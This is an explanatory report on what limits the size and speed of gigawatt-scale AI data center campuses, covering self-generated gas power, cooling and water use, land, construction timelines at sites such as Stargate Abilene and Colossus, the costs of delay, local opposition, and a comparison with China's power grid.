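A campus that generates its own electricity is limited by equipment, fuel and permits, but these limits are usually easier to overcome than a long wait for the grid. Small turbines and engines take one to three years to arrive, while firm grid service often takes three to seven. An owner in a hurry can afford the extra cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, so four months of those payments would cover a plant that supplies one gigawatt of IT power.

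Many companies would struggle to use the fastest version of this approach at once. SpaceXAI's rented fleet took up 67% of the order book of its main supplier, Solaris, so a second company of the same size could not have rented a similar fleet from Solaris. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 GW have plans to generate their own power. Only a small fraction of that capacity is operating, and local opposition and doubts about reliability are growing.

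The limits also become more serious as a site grows. A 5 GW campus would need about 165 turbines of 35 MW and 1.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day, slightly more than the pipeline to Hyperion's plants can carry. This gas is only about 1% of US production, so the country has enough fuel. However, the plant would have the potential to emit about 4,800 tons of NOx a year, and it would probably need several pipelines so that one failure couldn't shut down everything. For a campus of 1 or 2 GW in a place with clean air and a large gas pipeline nearby, none of these looks like a hard limit.

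SpaceX warns investors in its *S-1/A* that its ability to expand depends partly on affordable gas, available turbines, and regulations that continue to allow large gas plants. The company is also buying grid power where it can, from the Tennessee Valley Authority and for a planned third campus in Arizona, where it says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

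## Does cooling limit how much compute one site can hold?

Cooling limits a site mainly by using electricity that could otherwise run computers. A campus that draws a gigawatt has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. It can do this almost anywhere with enough fans, but cooling without water usually takes more power, especially on hot days.

### From the chip to the outside air

In a modern AI server, a metal **cold plate** sits on each chip. Coolant flows through the plate and carries the heat out of the rack to a heat exchanger. There, the coolant warms a separate loop of water, which carries the heat out of the computer hall. Both loops are closed, so the same liquid can circulate for years. Designs differ mostly in how they move the heat from the water to the outside air.

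A **dry cooler** is a large radiator with fans. It uses little power, but it can't cool water below the outside air temperature. A **chiller** is a refrigerator whose compressors can cool water well below that temperature. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow the heat off its coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a **cooling tower**, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An **adiabatic cooler** is a dry cooler that sprays mist into the incoming air on hot days.

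Some power plants discharge their heat into a river instead. A river would need a flow of about 80 cubic meters a second to absorb a gigawatt of heat while warming by 3°C. Epoch AI notes that the Clean Water Act regulates such discharges because they can harm aquatic wildlife.

Air alone can cool an ordinary 10 kW rack. If the air warms by 10°C on its way through, the rack needs about 0.8 cubic meters a second. A 100 kW rack of the same size would need ten times that flow and about a thousand times the fan power, because fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 2.4 liters a second would be enough to cool the 100 kW rack. With liquid cooling, Microsoft fits about 140 kW into each rack at its Fairwater sites and 1,360 kW into each row, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

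### How much water would a gigawatt evaporate?

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules (MJ). A gigawatt is 1,000 MJ a second, so a campus that rejected all its heat this way at full power would need:

- 1,000 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 408 kg of water a second
- 408 kg × 86,400 seconds ≈ 35 million kg, or 35,000 cubic meters, a day

That is about 9.3 million US gallons a day. The campus would have to take in more, because minerals build up in the remaining water and the operator must flush some of it away. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that US data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw. At that ratio, the campus would withdraw 12.4 million gallons a day. A presentation from the University of Arizona's Water Resources Research Center (2026) gives an industry average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling,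 or 11.4 million gallons a day for the campus.

Real AI campuses use much less water because they evaporate only part of their heat, or none.

| Site | Gallons a day | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, all heat evaporated | 9,300,000 | Calculated evaporation at full power |
| Hyperion | 1,500,000 | Expected average |
| Colossus 2, with 400 MW of IT power | 730,000 | Estimated average evaporation |
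| Fairwater Wisconsin | 700,000 | Peak request |
| Colossus 1 | 381,000 | Average in its highest billing period of 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,100 | Expected average for maintenance |

*From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026) estimated the Colossus 2 figure by counting about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units and assuming that the adiabatic units would use water 30% of the time. The Colossus 1 figure comes from the site's utility bills. *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that early projections had put the site's water use at more than a million gallons a day.

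Abilene uses air-cooled chillers and evaporates no water. According to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), filling the cooling loops takes a million gallons for each of the eight buildings, and maintenance takes about 50,000 gallons per building a year. If Abilene removed all its heat by evaporating water, at full power it would use as much water in about 18 hours as the initial fill of all eight buildings. Crusoe says systems like Abilene's are rare at this scale because they cost more to own and maintain.

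These figures leave out the water that power plants use. Melissa Scanlan, director of the UWM Center for Water Policy, pointed out that a closed-loop data center might use more water in total once electricity generation is included. That depends on the power plant, since the simple turbines at Colossus 2 use no water to generate power but many steam plants do.

A water utility has to build for the day of highest demand, so annual averages can be misleading. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons a day in Wisconsin, although its average use would be only 23,000. That peak is about 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical customers. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) reports that over 90% of the site's capacity uses a closed loop, and that only the remaining servers need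 water, on the hottest days. Han and colleagues estimate that they need it for no more than 480 hours a year.

Few utilities could supply a gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation from their spare capacity. Such a campus would need 12.4 million gallons of water a day. In the last federal survey, from 2006, US water systems serving more than 500,000 people could treat an average of 9.4 million gallons a day beyond their peak demand.

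### Why the hottest day sets the limit

Cooling without water avoids this problem but leaves less power for computers. If the peak PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.4, a 1 GW supply can run 714 MW of computers instead of 833 MW, a loss of about 140,000 H100e with Colossus 2's chips. Abilene's peak PUE is 1.43, though part of that comes from electrical losses.

Hot weather raises the peak because a chiller has to work harder to push heat into hotter air. The least power it can use, as a share of the heat it removes, is:

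(T<sub>hot</sub> − T<sub>cold</sub>) ÷ T<sub>cold</sub>

T<sub>cold</sub> is the temperature of the water it supplies and T<sub>hot</sub> is the temperature of its outdoor coils, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Suppose the coils are 15°C hotter than the air and a real chiller needs twice the theoretical minimum. Its compressors would then use these shares of the heat removed:

| Temperature of the water supplied | Air at 15°C | Air at 42°C |
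|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 7% | 25% |
| 40°C | 0% (a dry cooler is enough) | 11% |

Air at 42°C (107°F) is realistic for Arizona in June. A campus there might need its full cooling power for only a few dozen hours a year, but its power supply has to cover those hours, and some of that supply is unused the rest of the year. An owner could install more computers than the site can run at full speed on the hottest afternoons and slow some of them down at those times, as a customer with interruptible service would.

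Evaporation reduces this peak because wet surfaces can be much cooler than the air around them. At 42°C and 10% humidity, evaporating water can cool to about 20°C. Evaporation therefore saves the most power in deserts, where water is often scarcest.

Estimates of how much electricity evaporative cooling saves vary widely. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that it uses 25 to 35% less electricity than air cooling, especially in summer. If an evaporative campus had a peak PUE of 1.2, that would imply 1.6 to 1.85 for a dry one. Abilene's 1.43 suggests that the companies' figure is too high for new AI campuses. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry data center had an annual average PUE only 6 to 10% higher than its evaporative data center's.

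A higher PUE is a smaller problem if the owner can add generation. Running 833 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.4 takes 1,167 MW of supply. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, turbines for the 167 MW above 1 GW would cost about $300 million, or around 1% of the campus's cost.

### How much does warmer coolant help?

Running the coolant warmer lets dry coolers remove more of the heat. Nvidia's Rubin servers can take coolant at up to 45°C (113°F), and it leaves at about 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Liquid cools every component, so the servers have no fans. In earlier liquid-cooled racks, air still removed about 20% or more of the heat. Nvidia says dry coolers can remove all the heat in favorable climates, and that in some others chillers might run for about 1% of the year.

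The company claims that this design uses almost no cooling water, compared with 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year for a conventional system with cooling towers. It also claims that liquid cooling can save a 50 MW data center more than $4 million a year in energy and water. At that rate, a gigawatt campus would save $80 million a year, which is small next to its $32 billion cost. Running more chips on the same power supply is probably worth more.

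Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that no chillers were necessary with water at 45°C, and that the change would save about 6% of the world's data center power. Alex Cordovil, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network (*Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*) that an Nvidia speaker had made the same case in 2024. He said operators have preferred to keep their chips cooler so that they run faster, and will want chillers available for heat waves.

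Cordovil's second point matters for the size of a site because the power supply has to cover the chillers even if they run for only 1% of the year and use little energy, unless the owner slows the computers. In the example above, warmer water cuts the compressors' peak power draw from 25% of the heat to 11%. A campus in Wisconsin has a better chance of needing no chillers.

### How much land does a gigawatt need?

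The Abilene site covers 875 acres, or about 1,060 acres per gigawatt of IT power. The Next Web reported that Meta bought another 1,400 acres for Hyperion in 2026, which brought the campus to roughly four times the size of Central Park, or about 3,400 acres. Meta plans 5 GW of IT power there, which works out to about 680 acres per gigawatt. Sites this large are hard to find near cities but not in rural Louisiana or west Texas.

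The cooling equipment takes up very little of this land. Fairwater Wisconsin has 172 cooling fans, each 20 feet across. If they serve the 369 MW that was running in July 2026, each fan removes about 2 MW of heat, and a gigawatt of computers would need around 470 of them. Packed side by side, they would cover a little over four acres. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha building handle 15 MW per fan, so a gigawatt would need about 67 fans and half an acre. The equipment also needs room for air to circulate, but even ten times the space would be a small part of the site.

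The atmosphere can also absorb this much heat. At typical use, the Abilene campus gives off about 230 watts of heat per square meter of its land, roughly what the sun delivers there averaged over day and night.

### Can a lack of water stop a campus?

Water shortages have delayed some projects. Han and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics that within five years water will matter more than access to power in choosing data center sites. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". A data center in an Indiana innovation district may have to run below full capacity until 2031, when it is due to receive its full 8 million gallons a day.

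A developer who can't get water can often switch to dry cooling. The developer Beale Infrastructure planned to use city water at Project Blue, a 290-acre site near Tucson, Arizona, and had offered to build a $100 million pipeline for reclaimed water. In August 2025, the city council unanimously refused to annex the land, which ended the plan for city water. Beale switched to a closed loop with air cooling. In December, state regulators voted 4 to 1 to approve a power agreement, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

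The refusal didn't stop the project, but it changed the cooling and probably the tenant. The project lost its expected operator, Amazon Web Services, because of the new design. "Amazon is out because they can't live with air cooling," an anonymous source told the Arizona Daily Star. Beale was reportedly negotiating with Meta to take Amazon's place.

Google also gave up evaporative cooling at its first Arizona data center. The company presents this as a matter of values, but a state utility commissioner said Google had originally proposed evaporative cooling, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026). The developers of the Stargate campus in New Mexico bought rights to 2,400 acre-feet of water a year, or about 2.1 million gallons a day, from a sod farm. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle announced the switch from gas turbines to fuel cells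 after a report that the project would need nearly a million gallons a day. Trouble over air permits gave the developers another reason to switch.

In California's Imperial Valley, the developer of what could be the state's largest AI data center is suing the local irrigation district for 287 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). Fadilpasic's *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (2026) reported in August that the developer wants to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland. If the developer loses, it may have to redesign the cooling or find other water.

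Louisiana, by contrast, sets few limits on how much groundwater Hyperion can pump. Meta registered the campus for 8.4 billion gallons a year, or 23 million a day, but expects to use only 500 to 600 million a year, according to WBRZ's *Meta's Louisiana data center causing concern over water usage* (2025). A simulation at Louisiana State University found that 17 years of pumping at the maximum could lower groundwater by more than 65 feet beneath parts of the site, which could cause the land to sink and salt water to enter the supply. Pumping at the maximum could therefore make the aquifer a limit on the site, though Meta expects to use only about a fifteenth of that amount.

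A site short of fresh water can also use recycled wastewater. In October 2025, SpaceXAI began building a plant in Memphis that could treat up to 13 million gallons a day, slightly more than a gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation would need. *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) reports that the company hoped to build the plant for $80 million, while the local utility had estimated $200 million. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the cost of a gigawatt campus. SpaceXAI stopped work in April 2026 to focus on Colossus 2 and has since promised to restart in 2027, Wastewater Digest reported. Until the plant opens, the Memphis data centers will keep using the city's drinking water.

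## How quickly can a campus be built, and what slows it?

By December 2026, three American campuses had passed 1 GW of facility power, each 1.3 to 2.4 years after land clearing began. Walls and roofs go up quickly, so the opening date usually depends on the electrical work, cooling, final tests or power supply.

### How long the first gigawatt sites took

Epoch AI measures build times between three milestones. It counts construction as starting when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or building work. It counts a site as operational when documents or images indicate that at least one building is running. The last milestone is 1 GW of facility power, which a campus can reach before it is finished. The sample is small and covers only US campuses, including ones for Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Because new images and permits arrive at intervals, a site may already have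 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch first records it above 1 GW.

Epoch AI's first estimates of how long a campus takes to reach a gigawatt, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. All of them relied on forecasts because no site had reached a gigawatt at the time, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The table compares these November 2025 forecasts with Epoch's latest dates. The latest dates are based on IT power, so the "reached 1 GW" column converts it to facility power using a site-specific ratio between 1.2 and 1.43.

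| Site | Land clearing | First operational | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | Mar 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | Mar 2026 | No longer expected | – |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Sept 2025 | May 2026 | Apr 2027 (projected) | 5 years |
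| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | July 2026 | Nov 2026 (estimated) | 2.4 years |

Epoch's forecasts were too optimistic even a few months ahead. Counting from early November 2025, the three sites that reached a gigawatt took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as predicted. Some of the newer dates are inferred. Epoch dated New Carlisle's latest buildings to March based on how long earlier ones had taken, but Cleanview's separate satellite analysis has the site passing 1 GW that month.

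Fairwater Atlanta is a borderline gigawatt campus. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, it has had 636 MW of IT power since June 2026, with no further growth projected. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map that uses Epoch's data, lists its facility power as 859 MW. Two more buildings are under construction there, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will rent them.

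The five-year figure for Prometheus overstates how long Meta's current methods take, because it counts from the 2022 land clearing for two conventional buildings. Meta didn't clear the northern area, where most of the tents now stand, until June 2025.

Colossus 2 was the fastest, but it started with an existing building. The first land clearing that Epoch AI recorded was next to it.

### What has to happen, and in what order?

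Once a developer has land, permits and a plan for power, Bizety's *AI Factory* (2025) allows six months for design and financing, 16 to 30 months for the building with its power and cooling equipment, and three to six months to install and test the computers. The total is about two to three and a half years. Buying the land and getting permits can push it past four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026).

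Construction starts with foundations, a frame and a roof. Many builders use precast concrete panels to save time. Once the roof is on, electricians fit out the switchgear and battery rooms while pipe fitters install the coolant loops. Other crews set up chillers and generators outside. The substation or power plant goes up at the same time, and its developer has to order the transformers long before the building needs them.

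Racks arrive one hall at a time, once the hall has power and cooling. Engineers test each piece of equipment separately and then all of it together, including what happens when the main power supply fails. A fault found at this stage can be hard to reach because later work may have covered the cables or pipes.

Builders repeat this sequence for each building on a campus, starting each one before the previous one is finished. In late September 2025, Abilene's first building was running, crews were finishing the second, the third had some of its chillers, and the fourth had just got its roof. A campus can therefore start earning money a year or more before it is complete.

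The shell is a small part of the work. Archdesk, which sells construction software, attributes $335 million of the $540 million cost of a typical 60 MW AI data center to electrical and mechanical work, and $88 million to the shell and civil works.

At a data center project in New Jersey, the electrical and mechanical work took far longer than the building's shell. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast concrete and factory-built parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues found from satellite images that the shell went up very quickly. But late suppliers added two months, and in mid-December crews were still installing the second half of the chillers. The 50 MW was probably complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which is still quick by the industry's standards.

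Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but it has had to allow six to nine months at New Carlisle.

Waiting for power can delay a building that is otherwise ready. Meta used tents at Prometheus to save time, and Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reported that they took about half as long to build as the first five buildings, which took two to three years each. But an infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showed only four of the six southern tents giving off heat, and about 69% of the turbine capacity at the gas plant beside them was running. In the north, 12 tents looked complete, but none had its main power supply. Six of them, with about 154 MW of IT power, may have to wait until July 2028 for their gas plant, according to Epoch AI, which calls that date conservative.

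### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, develops the Abilene campus and leases the buildings to Oracle. Converge Digest reported that Crusoe financed the construction through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure.

Land clearing for the first two buildings began at the end of May 2024. Crusoe started on the other six in March 2025 and expected them to go live by mid-2026.

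| Buildings | Operational | Total IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW | State filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

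After the first building came into service, another followed every eight weeks on average. The start was less smooth than it appears in the table. Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September that the first phase was "up and running", but a few days earlier Epoch AI had still seen trucks and construction equipment around the second building.

Cleanview says the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction in September 2024, faster than any others it has measured. Epoch, which counts from land clearing, puts Building 1 at 16 months. The first two buildings had a head start because the site already had a substation that could supply both, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024.

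The later buildings fell behind. The third and fourth were due to finish in March 2026, according to their permits, and they looked complete from above on 24 March. But in April, Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational, which led Epoch AI to move its estimate of when these two would be operational from 1 April to late May. Epoch also moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, after examining them separately. *Where's Your Ed At*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, cited people with direct knowledge of the site who said the third building was fully constructed but nearly empty of equipment. Epoch's late May date may be slightly early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that the third and fourth buildings were still offline in June.

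**Power.** Abilene combines grid power with its own gas plant. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360 MW plant in August 2024 and received it six days later. It ordered ten aeroderivative turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. The first ten looked complete in March 2026. The old substation and the 360 MW plant could together supply roughly four buildings, so the rest of the campus depended on a second, 1 GW substation, which was close to completion in January and looked finished by July.

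Cleanview, citing The Information, wrote that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter. A building that has started operating may therefore need months of further repairs before its owner can rely on it.

About 3,000 people were working around the clock at Crusoe's Abilene site in July 2025, and Crusoe expected a peak of nearly 5,000. When the frame of the eighth building was completed that November, Crusoe thanked 7,000 tradespeople, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). The 7,000 may include people who had already left. The frame was finished a year before Epoch's estimated opening date for that building.

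OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a 600 MW expansion after long financing talks and a change in OpenAI's needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said its agreement with OpenAI for 4.5 GW across several sites was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* confirms that OpenAI gave up the expansion and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. The 600 MW and 900 MW figures may describe the same buildings, since 600 MW of IT power would need about 860 MW of facility power at Abilene's ratio of facility to IT power.

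In June, Epoch AI projected that Microsoft's part would open in two stages, in September and November 2027, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The land would then hold the 2.1 GW of capacity that OpenAI had wanted, but the chips would have two owners.

### What the 122-day figure leaves out

Colossus 1 is the usual example of a fast build. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 H100 chips in a closed Electrolux appliance factory, after others had told it to expect two years. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called this "superhuman".

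The factory already had walls, a roof, a water supply and an 8 MW electrical connection. Phoenix LLC had bought it for $35 million in December 2023, about nine months before the computers were running. *The Factory That Changed Everything* dates the project from that purchase, though the sale doesn't prove that anyone had started work. xAI built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million, and in July 2024 the local utility agreed to increase the site's supply to 50 MW and later 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board didn't approve the 150 MW until November 2024, after the 122 days were over. Until then, the site depended heavily on rented generators.

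Colossus 1 also began with a tenth of Abilene's present computing capacity. Its record shows how fast a company can install computers in a large empty building if it supplies its own power, but few sites have such a building, and a gigawatt campus would need several. Colossus 2 is a fairer comparison. The same company took about eight months to start its first computers there and almost 16 months to reach a gigawatt.

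### What does a gigawatt cost, and what does a month of delay cost?

In November 2025, Epoch estimated the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its current estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Almost all of the difference comes from the change of unit, because a gigawatt of server power needs 1.14 GW of IT power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion.

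| Cost per gigawatt of | Computers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power (2025) | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| IT power (2026) | $26 billion | $12 billion | $38 billion |
| Facility power, at a PUE of 1.2 | $22 billion | $10 billion | $32 billion |

About two-thirds of the money spent on a campus goes into computers. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed, so newer chips deliver more computing without making a gigawatt of chips much more expensive.

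The cost of the buildings is less certain. FMJ's *Cooling, Power & Speed* cites figures from the real estate firm JLL of $11.3 million per megawatt for a standard data center without computers, and more than $20 million for one with the dense liquid cooling that AI needs. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. If he meant per gigawatt of IT power, Abilene cost about $37 billion, rather than the $31.2 billion Epoch estimates using its standard rate.

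An idle campus loses money mainly because its chips become outdated. Because the cost per watt is almost flat, computing per dollar improves about as fast as computing per watt. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt in 2026, and Epoch projects about 2,000 for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, which implies an improvement of roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of buying a given amount of computing falls by about 2.2% a month. For a gigawatt of IT power that is complete but can't run, a month of delay costs:

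- Lost value of the computers: $26 billion × 2.2% ≈ $570 million
- Interest on the whole campus at 8% a year: $38 billion × 8% ÷ 12 ≈ $250 million

The total is about $820 million a month, or $27 million a day. A delay costs much less if the owner learns of it early enough to postpone buying the chips. Interest on $12 billion of buildings is $80 million a month, and the owner can buy better chips later for the same money. The delay at Abilene's nearly empty third building may have been this cheaper kind, if Oracle could use its chips elsewhere in the meantime.

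A developer that only rents out the building loses less from a delay. Archdesk's *2026 US Data Center Construction* (2026) puts the lost revenue at $14.2 million a month for a 60 MW data center, which scales to about $240 million a month for a gigawatt. None of these sums includes what an AI company could have earned by using the computers.

### How many projects are late?

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers due to open worldwide that year, with a combined demand of 16 GW. It expected 30 to 50% of them to be late (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Up to 11 GW of the capacity had been announced but showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

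Sightline counted about 12 GW due in the United States alone in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction. News outlets took this to mean that half of the country's new data centers were delayed or canceled, which Knuhtsen and colleagues consider badly misleading. Many of the late projects came from inexperienced developers who had announced dates they could never meet. One promised 300 MW in 2026 as the start of a 5 GW campus, but satellite images showed no physical progress. Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which also forecasts how much the largest cloud companies will build for themselves by the end of 2026. That forecast had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells it, and so has an interest in discrediting rival counts. Its argument that many announced dates were unrealistic is still convincing, because a project with no foundations in February was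 very unlikely to open that year.

That argument doesn't explain all the delays. SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, found that about 40% of projects due in 2026 were more than three months behind, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied the delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Delays of that length fit the record of the five sites Epoch forecast, which were all well under way and had rich customers. SynMax and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because SynMax compared progress with the companies' stated deadlines, while SemiAnalysis had already discounted the deadlines it didn't believe.

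Executives blame construction delays on shortages of electricians, pipe fitters and other skilled workers, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. Construction at Abilene is expected to employ 5,000 workers at its peak, or about 4,200 per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, the seven US Stargate sites, with more than 9 GW planned, would need about 38,000 workers if they all peaked at once. Other companies' campuses would be competing for the same trades.

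Builders can move some of the work into factories, where a smaller crew assembles electrical rooms and cooling units on a production line. But factory-built parts have to fit exactly and arrive in the right order, so a late supplier can still stop work at the site.

New chips can also force a redesign during construction. Core Scientific, a data center company, had promised to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including capacity at its campus in Denton, Texas. It had to change the infrastructure when Nvidia's GB200 design changed, and permits and bad weather caused more delay. At the end of October 2025, several buildings at Denton had no chillers.

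### Has local opposition stopped any gigawatt sites?

Local opposition has slowed gigawatt campuses and forced changes to them, but most of the projects it has stopped had not begun construction. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. A Pew survey from July and August found that 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

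Politicians have responded with moratoria, which freeze new building permits while a government studies the effects. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed them, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted them. None of the four had a data center. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. It would have had little effect because developers had planned less than 5 MW of capacity in the state.

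Counts of projects affected by local opposition depend on what they include. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's hand-checked list had eight contested, blocked or canceled projects and 96 sites that were operating or under construction. An Archdesk article citing the tracking group Data Center Watch gives much larger figures, with $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed and 54 local moratoria. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that nearly all the withdrawn or rejected projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Local opposition probably pushes some campuses to places with less of it, but nobody can count the sites that developers never proposed because of it.

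Two Stargate sites have faced local opposition after a company committed to building there. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, have fought a planned 1.4 GW campus, but its builders were working on the foundations by April 2026. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers, but the one planned there would have no more than 0.3 GW and belongs to a factory for AI servers.

The Stargate campus in New Mexico has had the most trouble. It has had problems with air permits, and in March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let its gas pipeline cross state land. Staff at FERC, which also regulates interstate pipelines, then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May FERC opened a full review of alternative routes. In June, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected no power until 2029. In November, Epoch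 AI still projected that the campus would be complete in 2028.

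## Does China find it easier to power a single site?

A very large data center is easier to power in China than in the United States, at least in China's north and west, where wind and solar farms can produce more electricity than local customers use. China has about three times as much generating capacity, and its developers get transformers in a third of the time. However, nobody has documented a Chinese campus that draws a gigawatt, and the Chinese campus with the best construction record has grown more slowly than Stargate Abilene.

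### The two power systems

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A campus that draws 800 MW on average uses about 7 TWh a year.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 4,160 GW (October 2026) | About 1,300 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| Growth in demand, two decades to 2025 | About 8% a year | Very little |
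| Price for data centers, per kWh | 3 to 9 cents | About 9 cents |

China's generating capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Electricity demand grew much more slowly, by 3.7% year on year in the first ten months, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026).

The tenfold difference in new capacity overstates China's lead, because most of what China adds is wind and solar power. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026), and China's State Council counts more than 430 GW of wind and solar in that year's total. The other 110 GW or so is still twice what the United States added that year from all sources. American developers plan a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information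 Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar, wind and batteries make up 93% of that, which leaves only about 6 GW of plants that can run for days in any weather.

Reserve margins are harder to compare, because American grid operators calculate them by region and China's national totals don't show how much capacity is available at the peak. Excluding wind and solar, China has about 2,120 GW of capacity, or 1.7 times its average demand of roughly 1,230 GW. The margin at the peak is much smaller, since peak demand is well above the average and some plants are always out of service. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need. PJM, by contrast, is already nearly 7 GW short for 2028.

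Electricity prices vary so much within China that a national average is of little use. China Daily (2026) cites a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American price. That is below the normal tariff even in Inner Mongolia, one of the cheapest regions, where data centers pay 4 to 5 cents. The Post's figure may include subsidies. In November 2025, China began paying up to half the electricity bill of data centers that use Chinese chips, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. In the east, the price is generally above 0.6 yuan (about 9 cents) per kilowatt-hour, so a campus near Shanghai may pay as much as an American one.

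### Why a national surplus doesn't put a gigawatt at one site

A campus needs spare generation in its region, lines to carry the power to it, and a substation big enough to receive it. China's national power surplus does not guarantee any of these. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies said in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that each province mostly runs its own power system and the lines between provinces act mainly as one-way routes. The central government has called for regional power markets, but Hove says progress is slow.

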